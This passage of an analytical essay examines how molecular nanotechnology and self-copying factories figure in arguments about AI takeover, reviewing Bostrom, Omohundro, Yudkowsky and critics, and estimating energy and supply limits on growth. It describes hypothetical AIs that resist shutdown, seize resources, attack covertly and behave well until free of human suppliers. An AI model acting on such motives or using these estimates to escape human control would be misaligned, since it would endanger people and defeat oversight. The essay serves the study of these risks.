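Experiments with DNA have the opposite strengths. They can produce enormous numbers of identical objects at room temperature in water, and some of these objects can direct the making of copies. Paul Chaikin, Nadrian Seeman (who had served on the roadmap's steering committee) and colleagues at New York University published the best-known example in *Nature Materials* in 2017. They folded DNA into flat rafts and joined some of them in a pattern to act as a seed.

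Loose rafts in the same liquid attach to matching places on the seed. Ultraviolet light then links the new rafts to one another, and heat separates the finished copy from the original. Both can serve as seeds in the next round. After 24 rounds the group had more than 7 million copies, so the number multiplied by about 1.9 each round, close to doubling.

This is real exponential copying by an artificial structure, but every part of it depends on the laboratory. The researchers make the rafts beforehand from purified DNA, and they supply the light and heat that start and finish each round. The roadmap put the cost of producing purified DNA in bulk at the time at dollars per milligram or more, or at least a million dollars a kilogram. The copying stops when the loose rafts run out, because rafts can arrange other rafts into a pattern but can't make new rafts.

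## 2000 to 2026: molecular machines in arguments about AI catastrophe

Writers on AI risk use molecular machines to explain how an AI, which starts out as software, could come to control matter. They were doing so long before any laboratory could reliably place a pair of carbon atoms. Some describe a free-floating replicator, others a factory, and several don't say which they mean.

### Why almost any goal calls for matter

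The arguments begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would want energy and material to build and run more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, even though it would have no interest in wealth or power for their own sake. An AI that wanted only paperclips would need energy and material too. People may therefore be able to predict some of what a powerful AI will do without knowing its goal.

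Omohundro (2008) had made a similar argument about a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the same subject, he says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will steal resources, break into other computers to copy itself, and resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. The robot in his example needs no new manufacturing technology, because it can use other people's computers.

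A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the motive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would carry on as long as checking had no downside and no other action would serve its goals better.

Bostrom expects raw matter to serve almost any goal only once technology is mature, because its value depends on what an agent can do with it. Agents that can't turn "generic physical resources into useful infrastructure" may not find it worth gathering more. Powerful competitors could also make expansion pointless. A nanofactory alone doesn't meet Bostrom's condition of mature technology, because it accepts only prepared inputs.

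He also argues that an AI without serious rivals would have reason to develop better technology, including molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable", and self-copying spacecraft that could spread beyond the Solar System. Such a spacecraft would be a free-range replicator, though much larger than a germ, because it would have to find its own materials and energy wherever it landed.

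### Where "made of atoms" comes from

The best-known statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that an AI need not hate or love people, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote, saying that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources.

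People would be a very small part of those resources. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms weigh 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, or about 0.008 per cent of the 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms that Freitas estimated for all living things. An AI that spared everyone would give up very little carbon. The argument makes more sense as a claim about indifference. An AI rebuilding the Earth's surface would have no reason to work around the people living on it unless its goals gave it one.

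The chapter's sentence about atoms comes just after a description of an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. People who quote the sentence alone often leave out this assumption. An AI without such machines could still kill people, but it would have little use for their atoms.

### From jet fighters to "rapid infrastructure"

In May 2000, Yudkowsky joined a mailing-list debate about Freitas's paper on grey goo. He supported Finney's criticisms and added that tiny weapons would arrive fairly late. He expected the first military products to be things like diamond-based jet fighters, followed by nuclear weapons produced in huge numbers. Humanity would have to survive those, he argued, before anyone could destroy the biosphere with replicators. In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler made a similar argument about ordinary weapons.

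Yudkowsky also thought Freitas had made the replicators too easy to beat. Military machines would hide from the defenders instead of waiting for a net to sweep them up. Freitas had also assumed that one radiation strike would disable an air-fed machine. Yudkowsky pointed out that this assumption is cautious for showing that a machine can work, but not for finding the fastest rate at which it could multiply. He wanted the calculation repeated for machines that could survive a thousand or ten thousand times as much damage. Such machines would probably need much less of the graphite shielding that makes up most of Freitas's design.

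His message doesn't mention AI. Other writing from the early transhumanist movement, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits, did connect AI with nanotechnology, but as the remedy for its dangers. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reviews arguments that people should hurry to build a friendly AI before nanotechnology could wipe them out. The post treats these arguments mainly as a cautionary example, because anyone who multiplies a guessed probability by the value of humanity's survival can justify almost any demand for money.

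By 2008 Yudkowsky was describing AI as the danger and nanotechnology as its tool. He used the term "rapid infrastructure" for equipment that would let an AI act on the physical world at its own speed instead of waiting for people. An AI with it wouldn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. He gave molecular nanotechnology as the main example but allowed for other kinds. His passage about rearranging the solar system covers both takeover and the later use of matter, and he doesn't specify there whether the machines are factories, replicators or both.

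### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates takeover from construction more. In its takeover scenario, an AI prepares in secret and then attacks everywhere at once. If its weapon, biological or mechanical, can copy itself, the AI can start with a tiny amount. Such a weapon is a free-range replicator designed to defeat people. Bostrom also considers an AI that gains power by manipulating politics and markets or by taking over existing weapons. That might be slower, but the AI wouldn't have to invent a new weapon.

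Bostrom imagines an AI using nanotechnological factories and assemblers to cover the Earth with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers. People could die from losing their habitat, even if the AI never attacked them. The factories come with power and cooling equipment, which Phoenix's 2003 design would also need. Bostrom suggests that the construction might take only days or weeks, which is a much bolder claim than saying that it would happen.

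### The 2022 list and the "diamondoid bacteria"

The most detailed machine appears in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". He usually illustrates this with nanotechnology. In his story, the AI gets people to make biological components whose purpose they don't know. The components form a small first factory, which builds free-living replicators he calls "diamondoid bacteria". The replicators spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

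The story therefore uses both kinds of machine. The first factory depends on what people supply, while the replicators run on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air, essentially like the machine in Freitas's 2000 paper. Yudkowsky gives no design for the step from the supplied factory to the self-sufficient replicator. An older version, quoted in a comment on titotal's 2023 post about the scenario, skips the same step. It begins with an artificial ribosome under acoustic control, which resembles the published assemblers that take their instructions from pressure pulses, and a few stages later the AI "just moves atoms around".

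The AI uses the replicators to kill people and doesn't need them to convert the biosphere. The scenario so avoids most of Freitas's limits on heat and scarce elements, which apply to machines that consume the biosphere. But each replicator would still need a working metabolism and a way to survive outdoors.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument that manufacturers have no reason to build free-range replicators is weaker when applied to an AI that meant to kill everyone. Such an AI would also kill the people who run its refineries and power stations. It would then need either robots to do their work or machines that didn't depend on it, so self-sufficiency would be very valuable to it.

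Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky describes people using molecular machines. He thinks that whoever first controls a powerful AI may have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one, and his example is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. The nanomachines would have to find the chips in an extremely complicated open environment. He uses the example to show roughly how much power such an act would take, and doesn't recommend carrying it out.

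### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a wider audience. Its long central story relies less on a sudden molecular attack. The AI starts with existing resources, including computers, money and people willing to work for it, and it uses an engineered disease. More advanced molecular technology comes later. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible course of events. They are confident that people would lose to a much more intelligent opponent but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without predicting its moves.

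This order of events is easier to defend because the AI can become dangerous without a finished replicator and can use human industry while it develops its own.

| Text | Machine | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Factory-made weapons, with free-range replicators later | War, with no mention of AI |
| Omohundro, 2008 | None in particular | Gaining resources of any kind |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Unspecified molecular nanotechnology | Takeover and conversion of matter |
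| Bostrom, 2012 | Unspecified molecular manufacturing, and self-copying spacecraft | Gathering and using resources |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A self-copying weapon, then factories and assemblers | Takeover, then construction |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | A small factory, then free-range replicators | Takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Existing industry and engineered disease, then molecular machines | Takeover, then use of the Earth's resources |

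### Could anyone build the replicator?

The sharpest technical criticism of the 2022 scenario is *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger bhauth. Starting from Yudkowsky's description of the diamondoid bacteria, bhauth argues that no microscopic self-copying machine could both work in a fundamentally different way from living cells and outperform them.

Much of bhauth's argument is about the inside of such a machine. Without water between them, the parts would clump together, a problem that Richard Jones had also raised. A vacuum would be worse, because a living machine has to keep moving chemicals in and out, and some gas would leak in each time. Yet building diamond requires a high vacuum, because the fragments involved are so reactive. bhauth also doubts that a machine with a diamond shell could reproduce, since there is no way to remove carbon from the shell at low temperature.

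The central claim is that controlled chemistry needs flexible molecules like enzymes, which change shape as they bind their ingredients and drive a reaction. At ordinary temperatures these molecules shake violently, so fixing one to a rigid arm wouldn't hold it steady enough to place an atom. A machine that makes its own fuel and chemicals would therefore need enzymes, and ribosomes to build them. That would make it a living cell, and its only use for rigid arms would be to make more of them.

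These objections are much stronger against a free-range replicator than against a factory. A factory can keep its vacuum behind one large wall, get its power through a cable and buy chemicals made elsewhere. bhauth's objection to vacuum pumps is that they would use too much energy for a replicator to compete with ordinary life. That would handicap a machine living in the wild, but not a factory with an electricity supply. The design for the floating Merkle-Freitas assembler also offers a theoretical answer to the question about the diamond shell. The assembler never opens its shell, because it pushes the product out through a sealed hole.

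Thomas Kwa, who wrote the most popular comment on the post, asked what was wrong with the molecular tools that Freitas and others had simulated, which look nothing like enzymes. The Canadian experiments of 2026 strengthen his point, since the tools they used were rigid and usually worked. The experiments also partly support bhauth's argument that a rigid arm can't sense whether a reaction has happened, because the Canadian group has to check with a full-sized microscope, which a machine the size of a bacterium couldn't carry.

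Another commenter objected that bhauth considers one design change at a time, when several changes together might avoid a problem. For example, electrical or mechanical power can cross the wall of a vacuum chamber more easily than fuel molecules can. The same commenter suggested using biological machines to multiply and eat the biosphere, and dry factories to make products that life can't. This is probably the best reply to the post, because bhauth's case against mechanical replicators rests largely on how good biological ones are. But it means giving up the diamondoid bacteria. In a later review of the post, bhauth stood by its conclusions and called artificial pathogens a major concern.

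A second critic, titotal, is a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines what researchers had achieved. It traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky, then follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

titotal examines one of the collaboration's early simulations, of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Bonding the carbon to the diamond was easy. The difficulty came when the tool pulled away, because it could take the carbon with it. The version with germanium atoms failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and the version with silicon failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. A later simulation found that the germanium version worked every time, a result that titotal thought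 suspicious.

Laboratory work on diamond went no further. Philip Moriarty told titotal that his group gave up on it ten months into a planned five-year project. The surface was so hard to image that nobody could have told whether a reaction had worked. The group moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. This history led titotal to conclude that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had "turned out to be too hard". The Canadian results have since made that conclusion out of date for silicon, though not for diamond. They don't affect titotal's larger point, that a free-living machine would also need ways to collect carbon, get energy and move.

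Yudkowsky has defended the general idea in an exchange with titotal. He argued that machines made of densely bonded material could be far stronger than cells, whose parts he described as held together by something like static cling. He thought evolution never produced such machines because it works through small changes and has great difficulty producing things like freely turning wheels. titotal objected that this badly misdescribes biology. Strong bonds run along the whole length of a protein, and weaker forces fold it into shape. A protein can often refold after heat has disrupted it, and its flexibility is part of what makes it useful. titotal is right about the chemistry, but stronger materials would still be an advantage to a weapon if somebody could make a working machine from them. The real disagreement between the two is over whether anybody could.

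### How quickly could an AI get there?

Molecular nanotechnology could be possible and still be developed too late to matter in an AI takeover. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, it would take at least another 60 years, if it ever came. AI might speed this up, but quantum chemistry calculations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and experiments take longer because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI learning the board game Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but no laboratory can run experiments that fast.

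One commenter answered that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or months, if nobody noticed what it was doing. Another thought that it could apply almost unlimited labour to the theory and perhaps find faster approximations. A third said that the AI might need much better computers to invent nanotechnology, but might need nanotechnology to build those computers.

Suppose the work would take people 60 years. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 30 years if experiments account for half of that time, or six if they account for a tenth. The AI could shorten this by running many experiments at once, but it would need many laboratories, which people could see. titotal expected that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project.

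Yudkowsky accepts that trial and error would be too slow. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be impractical, so an AI that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar problem. He also points out that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that fewer say so since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein structures. Those critics were wrong, but AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that people had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for diamond-building machines. The disagreement is mostly about how many experiments an extremely capable designer would need, and nobody has good evidence on that.

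Titotal's estimate is also limited to roughly the next decade and leaves out an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. One reader complained that this excludes what Yudkowsky is worried about. Titotal replied that the post was meant only to investigate one proposed method, not to refute AI risk as a whole.

One of bhauth's critics conceded that mechanical replicators might well multiply more slowly than the best bacteria. A slower replicator could still be dangerous if people failed to notice it, but it would be much less able to consume the biosphere before anyone could react.

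### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

None of these writers treats molecular machines as necessary for an AI catastrophe. Bostrom allows for other technologies and, in 2014, for takeover by political or financial means. Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology an example and a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. His 2022 list also includes AI systems that manipulate people or build more intelligent successors on hacked computers. Even bhauth says an AI might have plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity, and that only the worry about grey goo is a waste of time.

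Some sympathetic readers have wondered why the example gets so much attention. *For FAI*, a post by someone with experience in materials science, agrees that a smarter-than-human AI would be hard to control and enormously important, but says it is unclear whether molecular nanotechnology would be involved. An unnecessary example can do harm when readers judge the whole argument by it. titotal notes that the writer Émile Torres has cited the diamondoid bacteria as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

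Commenters on titotal's post argued about how much the example matters. One imagined Alice, who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter wrote that Alice may still be right, but that people should trust her prediction somewhat less. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

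The first commenter has the stronger argument, though perhaps only slightly. If people choose an example because it is the clearest they know, its failure is some evidence against the general claim. But that evidence is weak when other methods don't share the same flaw, and neither engineered disease nor control of existing weapons would depend on diamond chemistry.

The claim about atoms depends more on replicators. An AI could take power with existing technology, but it would need equipment to turn soil, oceans or people into something else. If free-range replicators are impossible or very slow, the AI needs some other way of processing ordinary matter, and anyone who predicts this conversion has to identify one.

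Self-copying machines may also depend on AI. *Grey goo requires AI* argues that they would be a grave danger only with a powerful AI inside them, because they would have to overcome human resistance and solve practical problems in many different environments. This is too strong, since bacteria spread through many environments without any intelligence. The argument fits large machines better, because a network of mines, refineries and factories would need constant planning to keep growing, and a capable AI could provide it.

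### Drexler on AI

Drexler has long rejected the swarm as a picture of his technology. In a response to a journal article, he called the grey goo scenarios "popular fantasies" and said they were based on statements about ideas that became obsolete within a few years of his first book.

Drexler proposes a similar change in how people picture advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task for people who decide how to use the results, rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. For instance, one service might design a molecule and another might check the design for dangers. His factory likewise divides up work that his 1986 assembler would have done alone.

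He thinks that somebody may eventually build dangerous agents, but that a world which had already used AI services to strengthen its defences could contain them. His 2024 post on proteins likewise treats AI as a tool that helps people design molecular machines. This picture is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, but it depends on the defences being ready before a hostile agent appears. Otherwise, the agent could use the same design services and any factories it could reach.

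## Does the need for purified feedstock and power limit an AI that wants matter?

People who say that factory designs made grey goo obsolete and people who expect an AI to use every atom within reach are often addressing different questions. One is whether self-copying machines could spread out of control by accident. Others are whether anyone, human or AI, would have a reason to build a machine that copies itself in the wild, whether such a machine could sustain itself on whatever matter it found, and whether a larger system of mines, power stations and factories could grow without human help. The factory design makes accidents much less likely. It is much weaker evidence about whether a whole industry could grow, which is what an AI with large plans for matter would need.

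### Accidents and motives

Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 argument is strongest when applied to accidents. A fault can't turn a fixed machine that runs on piped acetylene into one that forages for material, whether a person or an AI is in charge of it.

But their argument covers only accidents in the machinery. An AI that a company has told to raise output could keep expanding like the factory network in Dick's story "Autofac", even if every machine worked as its designers intended. Safe factories don't prevent this, because the fault lies in the AI's goal.

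Whether a machine can copy itself is also a poor guide to how much harm its owner could do. The Foresight Institute post on nanofactories compares how much a government would gain from capturing a machine fed with acetylene and one fed with ready-made blocks. Only the block-fed machine can copy itself, but the acetylene-fed machine can build the block-fed one and would bring the government much closer to mastering the technology. The post concludes that self-replication is essentially worthless as a measure of risk. That is overstated for accidents, since a machine that can't copy itself can't overrun anything, but it is right about misuse. An AI trying to expand would also gain more from the acetylene-fed machine.

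An AI that had killed its human suppliers would have a strong motive to build machines that could gather their own materials and energy. It might also have reasons not to, which the factory papers don't discuss. Free-range replicators would make more of themselves, using up matter that the AI wants for computers or paperclips. If they mutated, they could also compete with the AI for resources. Freitas and Merkle call the ability to evolve undesirable in a manufacturing system, and an AI with a fixed long-term goal would probably agree. Such an AI might use free-range replicators as a weapon, or to get through a period without industry, but it would have good reason to prefer factories for everything else.

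### Which matter is worth using

No published factory design works like the simplest version of the AI image, in which a molecular machine touches soil or flesh and turns it into something else. Freitas and Merkle describe the range of inputs that a self-copying machine might accept, from a hot plasma containing all 92 natural elements in equal numbers to finished motors and computer chips. Nanofactories need an input near the orderly end of this range.

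Preparing such an input can take more resources than the matter is worth. Rock, for example, supplies almost no energy, and changing the building material doesn't remove the problem. Freitas notes that designers could use aluminium oxide instead of diamond, and aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. There would be little reason for such machines to consume living things, which contain almost no aluminium, but they would still have no power deep underground.

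Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, but its usefulness depends on the factory's efficiency. Turning sugar into diamond releases about 2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of diamond. Drexler's 1992 factory would lose 1.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so sugar could in principle cover its needs. Phoenix's cruder factory uses 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. To power it with plants, an AI would have to burn at least 50 kilograms of them for every kilogram of product.

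An AI would usually get more energy by clearing plants away and collecting sunlight than by consuming them. On Freitas's figures, the living matter on an average square metre of land contains about 28 kilowatt-hours of energy. By Phoenix's estimates, a square metre of solar collector in a desert would deliver about 2.3 kilowatt-hours a day, so it would match that total in about 12 days, or perhaps a month in a cloudier place. Neither Freitas nor Phoenix makes this comparison, but it affects how to read Yudkowsky's line about people being made of atoms. An AI that planned more than a few weeks ahead would gain much more from the land that living things occupy than from their bodies. People would be no safer, because they need the land too. The comparison makes Bostrom's scenario, in which people die because an AI has built over their habitat, more plausible than one in which it harvests them.

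People could also cut off a nanofactory's supplies, and an AI depends on a second supply chain for the computers it runs on. In the personal blog post *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that the chip supply chain would hold back even a superintelligent AI. Every advanced chip depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers. Forward Future's *The bottleneck migrates* quotes a similar warning from the AI company Anthropic that the supply chain, rather than the model, could turn out to be the main limit on AI progress.

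The need for purified feedstock and power is the best reason to think that the factory design undercuts the image of an AI that consumes matter. If an AI had a nanofactory but no industry to supply it, the machine, however capable, would stop when the last gas cylinder ran out. If the AI had killed the people who make acetylene and chips, the AI would eventually stop running too.

### What living things show

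Bacteria show that something very small can feed itself in the wild. Freitas puts the smallest cells that can live independently at about 140 nanometres across, narrower than one of Phoenix's fabricators. Some underground species use metals in minerals instead of oxygen. Others, in a deposit called the Antrim Shale, produce about 12 million cubic metres of natural gas a day from the remains of algae that died 370 million years ago.

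But no species can eat everything. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Christoph Adami on *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes an illness like pneumonia. Its genetic instructions are valuable inside the nose but nearly worthless almost everywhere else, where it can't survive. Humans eat a wide range of foods, but Freitas and Merkle also quote a biochemist who notes that people must get about ten amino acids, along with minerals and vitamins, from their surroundings. Spreading can be difficult even where there is plenty to eat. Freitas reports that when engineers injected pollution-eating bacteria into the ground, the cells tended to stick to iron minerals in the soil instead of moving through the groundwater.

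A replicator could be dangerous even if it can consume only some kinds of matter. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them, so they could spread widely and be very hard to stop. Nobody has made one, and the scientists recommended that nobody should unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Researchers and policymakers met several times in 2025 to discuss which related work should go ahead, and they are still discussing it in 2026.

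A mirror bacterium would be a free-range replicator, although it would contain no diamond or mechanical arms. It would be dangerous because natural defences against it would be weak. It would probably find less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, since many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Judging from living things, then, a dangerous replicator seems quite possible, but one that can use any matter seems much less so.

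Living things process an enormous variety of material, but they divide the work. In a forest, beetles, fungi and many kinds of bacteria together consume nearly everything that dies, each breaking down what the others leave. Human industry divides work in a similar way, and an AI could too.

### A supply chain that copies itself

A nanofactory can't run without suppliers, but a system that includes them may not need anyone else. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's factory as containing devices that can't copy themselves individually but can do so as a group. The same reasoning applies if the group also includes a mine, a chemical plant and a power station. The whole system could then take in ore, air and sunlight, even though the nanofactory itself still accepted only acetylene.

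People have already built such a system on a very large scale. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who observed that all the factories in the United States together can clearly make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Critics have objected that this system includes people, who have to reproduce for it to continue. Freitas and Merkle reply that future medicine might stop people from ageing, and that a system which builds all its own machinery counts as self-replicating even when humans control it. That is a reasonable answer about the definition, but an AI that wants to do without people would still have to replace their labour.

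Freitas and Merkle also offer computer viruses as proof that machines can supply all the information needed to copy themselves. This is weak evidence, because a virus relies on computers that people build and maintain. Directing a mine when a pump breaks and the ore runs out is much harder, though capable AI might be able to take over tasks like this.

The idea of an industry that copies itself is older than any nanofactory design. In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities and power stations. He expected it always to remain under human control. Hall suggested a less exotic version, in which engineers choose existing industrial machines and add robots until the machines can make one another.

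In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt worked out a version for the desert. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* says they imagined it covering the alkali flats of southern New Mexico. Their robots, called auxons after the Greek word for growing, would be at most about the size of a small suitcase. As Freitas and Merkle describe the system, some robots would scrape up an inch of dirt and others would carry it to electric ovens, which would separate out the ten most common elements at up to 2,300 °C. Other robots would make and install new parts, solar panels and sections of the ceramic track they all run on. The colony would need only sunlight, dirt and air, and the number of robots would double every three to six months.

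The design has serious gaps. Lackner and Wendt never showed that the ten elements would be enough for every part, including the computer chips, and they admitted that hydrogen might leak badly at such temperatures. Even so, the proposal shows how a system could sustain itself on unprepared matter even if none of its machines could do so alone. None of the proposed robots is microscopic or works with individual molecules.

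Nanofactories would make this kind of closure easier. Microchips are usually the hardest part for a self-copying industry to make, because a plant weighing several tons produces chips weighing only a few ounces. Freitas and Merkle put the weight ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to 1. For a molecular arm making its own parts, the ratio would be only about 50 to 1. A factory that could build computers from the same feedstock as everything else would not need a large part of the chip supply chain that dnkhng describes, including ASML and its suppliers.

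They wouldn't replace the heavy equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, Freitas informally proposed in 1996 that a replicator works most efficiently on parts about the same size as its own. If that is right, nanoscale machines are best suited to handling molecules. An AI would still want excavators to dig up rock, so its operation would look much more like a mining district with a very good factory than a cloud of tiny robots.

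Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes this larger system as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra defines it as AI joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which together can keep growing without human thought or labour. If a plague killed everyone, the AI systems could repair their equipment, run their power stations and mine more material. Her definition doesn't require molecular manufacturing.

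### Two weeks of doubling

Phoenix's figures give an idea of how fast such a system might grow, though the following calculation isn't his. Start with one factory and suppose that it and all its descendants copy themselves every 12 hours. After 27 doublings, or 13.5 days, there would be

2²⁷ ≈ 134 million factories.

At 9.4 kilograms each, they would weigh about 1.3 million tonnes, roughly what the world's steelworks produce in six hours. Together they would make about 4.3 million tonnes of products a day, not far below the world's daily steel output.

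Power is a much bigger problem. At 200 kilowatts each, 134 million factories would draw about 27 terawatts. Humanity uses around 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, including fuel for cars and heating. If refrigeration raised the energy needed to Phoenix's limit of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the factories would draw about 45 terawatts.

Building the factories takes little energy compared with running them all at once. Phoenix calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy to make about 12,000 factories a day, not counting the feedstock. At 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making all 134 million would use less than four days of the world's electricity. But after 24 doublings, on the twelfth day, running every factory at once would take nearly all the electricity the world now generates.

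An AI could build its own power supply. Phoenix estimated that a square mile of desert receives more than 500 megawatts of sunlight, averaged over nights and seasons, and that collectors could turn about half of it into electricity. Supplying the factories' 27 terawatts would take about 280,000 square kilometres of collectors, or about 3 per cent of the Sahara. Doubling the factories nine more times would require nearly all the land on Earth. Even with perfect machinery, growth at this rate would therefore have to stop within three weeks of the first factory.

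Carbon would last much longer. Freitas estimates that the air contains 5.2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of it, which would supply the 134 million factories for about 330 years. Extracting it would need another 8 to 16 terawatts, if Drexler's estimate for his chemical processor is right. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview on AI-driven industry, also says that shortages of raw materials are not a hard barrier. Energy, and the equipment to collect it, would limit the factories first.

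### The slowest link

The 12-hour doubling time leaves out the time needed to build power and cooling equipment, as Karl objected to Phoenix in 2004. According to a 1980 NASA study of factories on the Moon, summarised by Freitas and Merkle, a self-copying system must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. According to the study, a machine added to fill one gap may also need parts that create another. Nanofactories that double every 12 hours will mostly stand idle if the chemical plants that feed them double only once a month.

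With solar power, the delay depends mainly on how much the collectors weigh. Phoenix had in mind a thin lens, perhaps filled with water, that would concentrate sunlight onto a small diamond cell. For such a collector to collect as much energy in three days as it took to make, in line with his estimate, the factory-made part can weigh only about 30 to 50 grams per square metre, less than ordinary office paper. That may be possible for a film of very strong material, but it leaves little weight for supports, wiring and protection from wind and sand.

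Each factory needs about 2,070 square metres of collectors and can make 32 kilograms of products a day. The table shows how long a factory would take to copy itself and its collectors if the collectors were heavier.

| Weight of collectors per square metre | Weight for one factory | Time to copy factory and collectors | Time for 27 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g, close to Phoenix's estimate | 100 kg | Nearly 4 days | More than 3 months |
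| 1 kg | 2.1 tonnes | 65 days | Nearly 5 years |
| 10 kg, like an ordinary glass panel | 21 tonnes | 21 months | 48 years |

The slow end of the table is probably too pessimistic, because an AI could buy glass and steel from existing industry, use water or sand for weight, or choose another source of power. But the table also leaves out the mines, chemical plants and cooling equipment. The table shows that the speed of molecular manufacturing matters much less than the weight and complexity of everything around the factory.

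Estimated doubling times for whole industries are therefore much longer than 12 hours. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated physical labour, notes that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. It tentatively suggests that robots able to build more robots could double in about a year, given plenty of AI labour but only current physical technology. Advanced nanotechnology might shorten that time. One reader of the essay thought the minimum doubling time would be longer for factories that run on solar panels. Forethought reports a similar result from tables of what each industry buys from the others. If labour were free, the whole economy could double roughly once a year, even under heavy regulation.

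Industry that doubled every year would grow far more slowly than grey goo, but still very fast for an economy, multiplying about a thousandfold in ten years. An AI that took over existing mines and power stations also wouldn't have to begin with a single machine, and could use them to build the parts of its system that took longest to make.

This growth would be easy to see, unlike a cloud of microbes, because it would involve power stations, mines and hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of solar collectors. People could attack these or refuse to sell parts for them. The need for supplies therefore gives people some control during the early years, as long as they recognise the danger and act together. They might not, since the same factories would be making cheap goods and large profits. An AI could also behave well until it no longer needed human suppliers.

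The order in which the technologies arrive could therefore determine how much protection the factory design gives. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three stages of industrial growth. First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. If nanofactories arrived before the robots, an AI using them would have to rely on people for feedstock, electricity and repairs. If Davidson and MacAskill have the order right, robots would already be running the mines and refineries when the first nanofactory was switched on, and people who wanted to cut off its acetylene would have to contend with the whole industry that made it.
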